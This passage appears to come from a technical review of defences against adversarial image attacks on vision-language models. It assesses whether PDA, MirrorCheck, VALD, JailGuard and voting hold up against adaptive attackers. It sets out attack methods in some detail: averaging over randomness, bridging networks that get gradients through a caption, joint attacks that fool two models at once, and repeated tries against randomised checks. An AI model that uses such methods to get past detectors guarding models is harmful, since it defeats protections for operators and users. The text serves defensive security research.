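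Two other results suggest that the attacks were too weak to show whether PDA holds against an attacker who knows it. The attack averaged over both sources of randomness resembles the full defence most closely, but on VQAv2 it did less damage to PDA than either of the narrower attacks. When Xu and colleagues raised the budget of the ordinary attack from 2/255 to 8/255, PDA's accuracy fell by only three points on each test set. Even at the larger budget, this attack did far less damage to the undefended model than Malik and colleagues' heavier attack, so it can't show how much a defence would withstand.

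#### MirrorCheck

MirrorCheck is harder to attack because it captions a picture and generates a new picture from the caption, and gradients can't pass through the caption's separate words. To get around this, Fares and colleagues trained a small network to predict the image generator's internal representation of the caption from the captioning model's. They then optimised the attack to produce the attacker's caption while keeping the original and generated pictures similar, averaging over the randomness and all ten encoders.

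With low or medium noise in the encoders' weights, MirrorCheck detected about 95% of these attacks using three encoders and more than 98% using seven or more. At the highest noise level, accuracy rose from 71% with one encoder to 99% with ten. The best results don't depend on keeping the choice of encoders secret from the attacker, because the defence used all ten.

The test used only ten pairs of pictures and targets. A detector that misses a quarter of such attacks would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The results are also suspiciously good, because an attack designed to avoid detection shouldn't be easier to detect than one that isn't. Against a transfer attack not designed to evade the detector, the same randomised method was about 91–92% accurate on the same captioning model with seven or ten encoders. The two test sets differ, which may explain part of the gap, but the detector-aware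 attack may also have failed to optimise properly. For example, its bridging network was trained only on clean pictures and might give poor guidance on perturbed ones.

#### Voting and detectors that compare copies

Kadvil and colleagues report no attack on VALD's whole pipeline. M-Attack accounts for only one of VALD's four types of alteration, but an attacker who knew the mixture could average over all four. VALD's first check may have the same weakness as the drift gate, since a perturbation that keeps the encoder's vectors stable passes straight to the unprotected model.

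The published comparisons also offer little evidence on this question. Fares and colleagues' main tests included JailGuard, SmoothVLM and DPS, but only against attacks designed without regard to the defences. The results for JailGuard and SmoothGuard in the earlier sections also come from such attacks. However, Sun and colleagues say that even patches designed to counteract the randomisation stay sensitive to random changes in their pixels.

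JailGuard may be especially vulnerable because it relies on disagreement between the answers to detect attacks. An attacker who uses EOT to make the perturbation work on every copy also removes that disagreement, even without targeting the detector.

Voting has a similar problem. If a perturbation has an independent 40% chance of working on each copy, a majority vote of nine copies gives the attacker's answer 27% of the time. If the attacker raises that chance to 60%, this rises to 73%, which is worse than the 60% for a single copy.

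### Can one perturbation fool two architectures?

An attacker who has the weights of both models can attack them together by adding their losses and following the gradient of the sum. If the attacker chooses the same false sentence as the target for both models and both produce it, the answers agree and the check passes, so the attacker doesn't have to attack the comparison step.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much harder this is. Suppose each model responds to small changes almost linearly, with gradients g_A and g_B that are unrelated and have values of similar size. To raise both losses, the attacker changes each pixel value k by the full budget ε in the direction given by the sign of the summed gradient. The effect on the first model is

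$$\varepsilon\sum_k g_{A,k}\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{A,k}+g_{B,k}) \;\approx\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_k |g_{A,k}+g_{B,k}| \;\approx\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}}\sum_k |g_{A,k}|$$

The first step holds because, on average, the two models share the total effect equally. The second holds for normally distributed values, because the sum of two unrelated values is typically √2 times as large as either. A joint attack therefore has about 71% of the effect on each model that an attack on that model alone would have. At 4/255, it would act on each model like a separate attack at about 2.8/255.

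That isn't much protection, since a separate attack at only 2/255 cut LLaVA's COCO score by almost three quarters. By the same reasoning, m unrelated models would require a budget √m times as large, or about 3.2 times for ten. If the models have similar encoders, their gradients partly align and the attacker needs a smaller budget. Real models aren't linear, and forcing two of them to write the same sentence may be harder than spoiling two captions. But different architectures alone give little reason to expect a joint attack to fail. Mahmood and colleagues' pair of image classifiers likewise gave no security once the attacker had both sets of weights.

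Among these results, MirrorCheck's adaptive test comes closest to a joint attack, since it targets a captioning model and ten encoders at once. The high detection rate could mean that such attacks are difficult, but the test used only ten pairs and the attack may not have worked properly, so it is weak evidence that a defence using two language models would hold.

If fooling both models at once is not hard, the check depends on the attacker not knowing which second model is used. An operator can keep that model private or choose it at random from a pool for each request. This helps because perturbations often transfer poorly between encoders. But many systems use the same few public encoders, so an attacker can compute one perturbation against all the likely candidates. If the service visibly refuses or slows down when its models disagree, the attacker can also tell whether an attempt has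 worked.

A better way to make a joint attack difficult is to use a second model that is hard to fool even when the attacker has its weights. In Malik and colleagues' transfer tests, LLaVA with the adversarially trained encoder AdvXL-G kept about two fifths of its COCO score when they attacked it directly, while LLaVA with CLIP lost nearly all of its score. A joint attack has to overcome that resistance as well. Most of the pair's security would then come from adversarial training, and the difference in architecture would add relatively little.

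### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

Defenders sometimes reply that no security measure is perfect and that it helps to make attacks slower and more difficult, which is a fair point for SmoothShift. An attack with up to five rounds of 100 steps needs up to 500 gradient computations per picture, or 10,000 if it averages over 20 settings at each step. At half a second per computation, the averaging raises the maximum time on one graphics card from about four minutes to about 83. The extra time would discourage someone who wants to attack thousands of different pictures, while the filter and shift add very little computation for the operator.

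The same reply is much less convincing for defences that run the model many times. In Kadvil and colleagues' tests, SmoothVLM added about 51 seconds to every picture. After roughly a hundred pictures, nearly all of them harmless, the operator would have used as much computing time as the attacker's 83 minutes. The attacker does the computation only once and can reuse the result. A jailbreak image that works for many requests can also be posted online, where others can copy it without repeating the computation.

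Random defences also let attackers try again. If a perturbation works on only 10% of draws, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Chen and colleagues' test excludes this because it keeps one setting for all the attack rounds on a picture. An operator could do the same by deriving the setting from the picture and a secret key, but an attacker could get a new draw by changing a single pixel. Limiting each user's attempts would help more, but it would not protect honest users who come across a doctored picture. Each of them gets a separate draw, and fooling one viewer in ten may be enough for the attacker.

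It is also hard to know how much accuracy a defence can lose under attack. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) points out that it is difficult to tell a more robust model from one that is merely harder to attack. The second kind can lose its advantage when someone publishes a better attack. Before 2022, the usual EOT attack would have suggested that a carefully built random-transformation defence lost only 19% of its accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues then improved the attack, and the same defence lost 83%.
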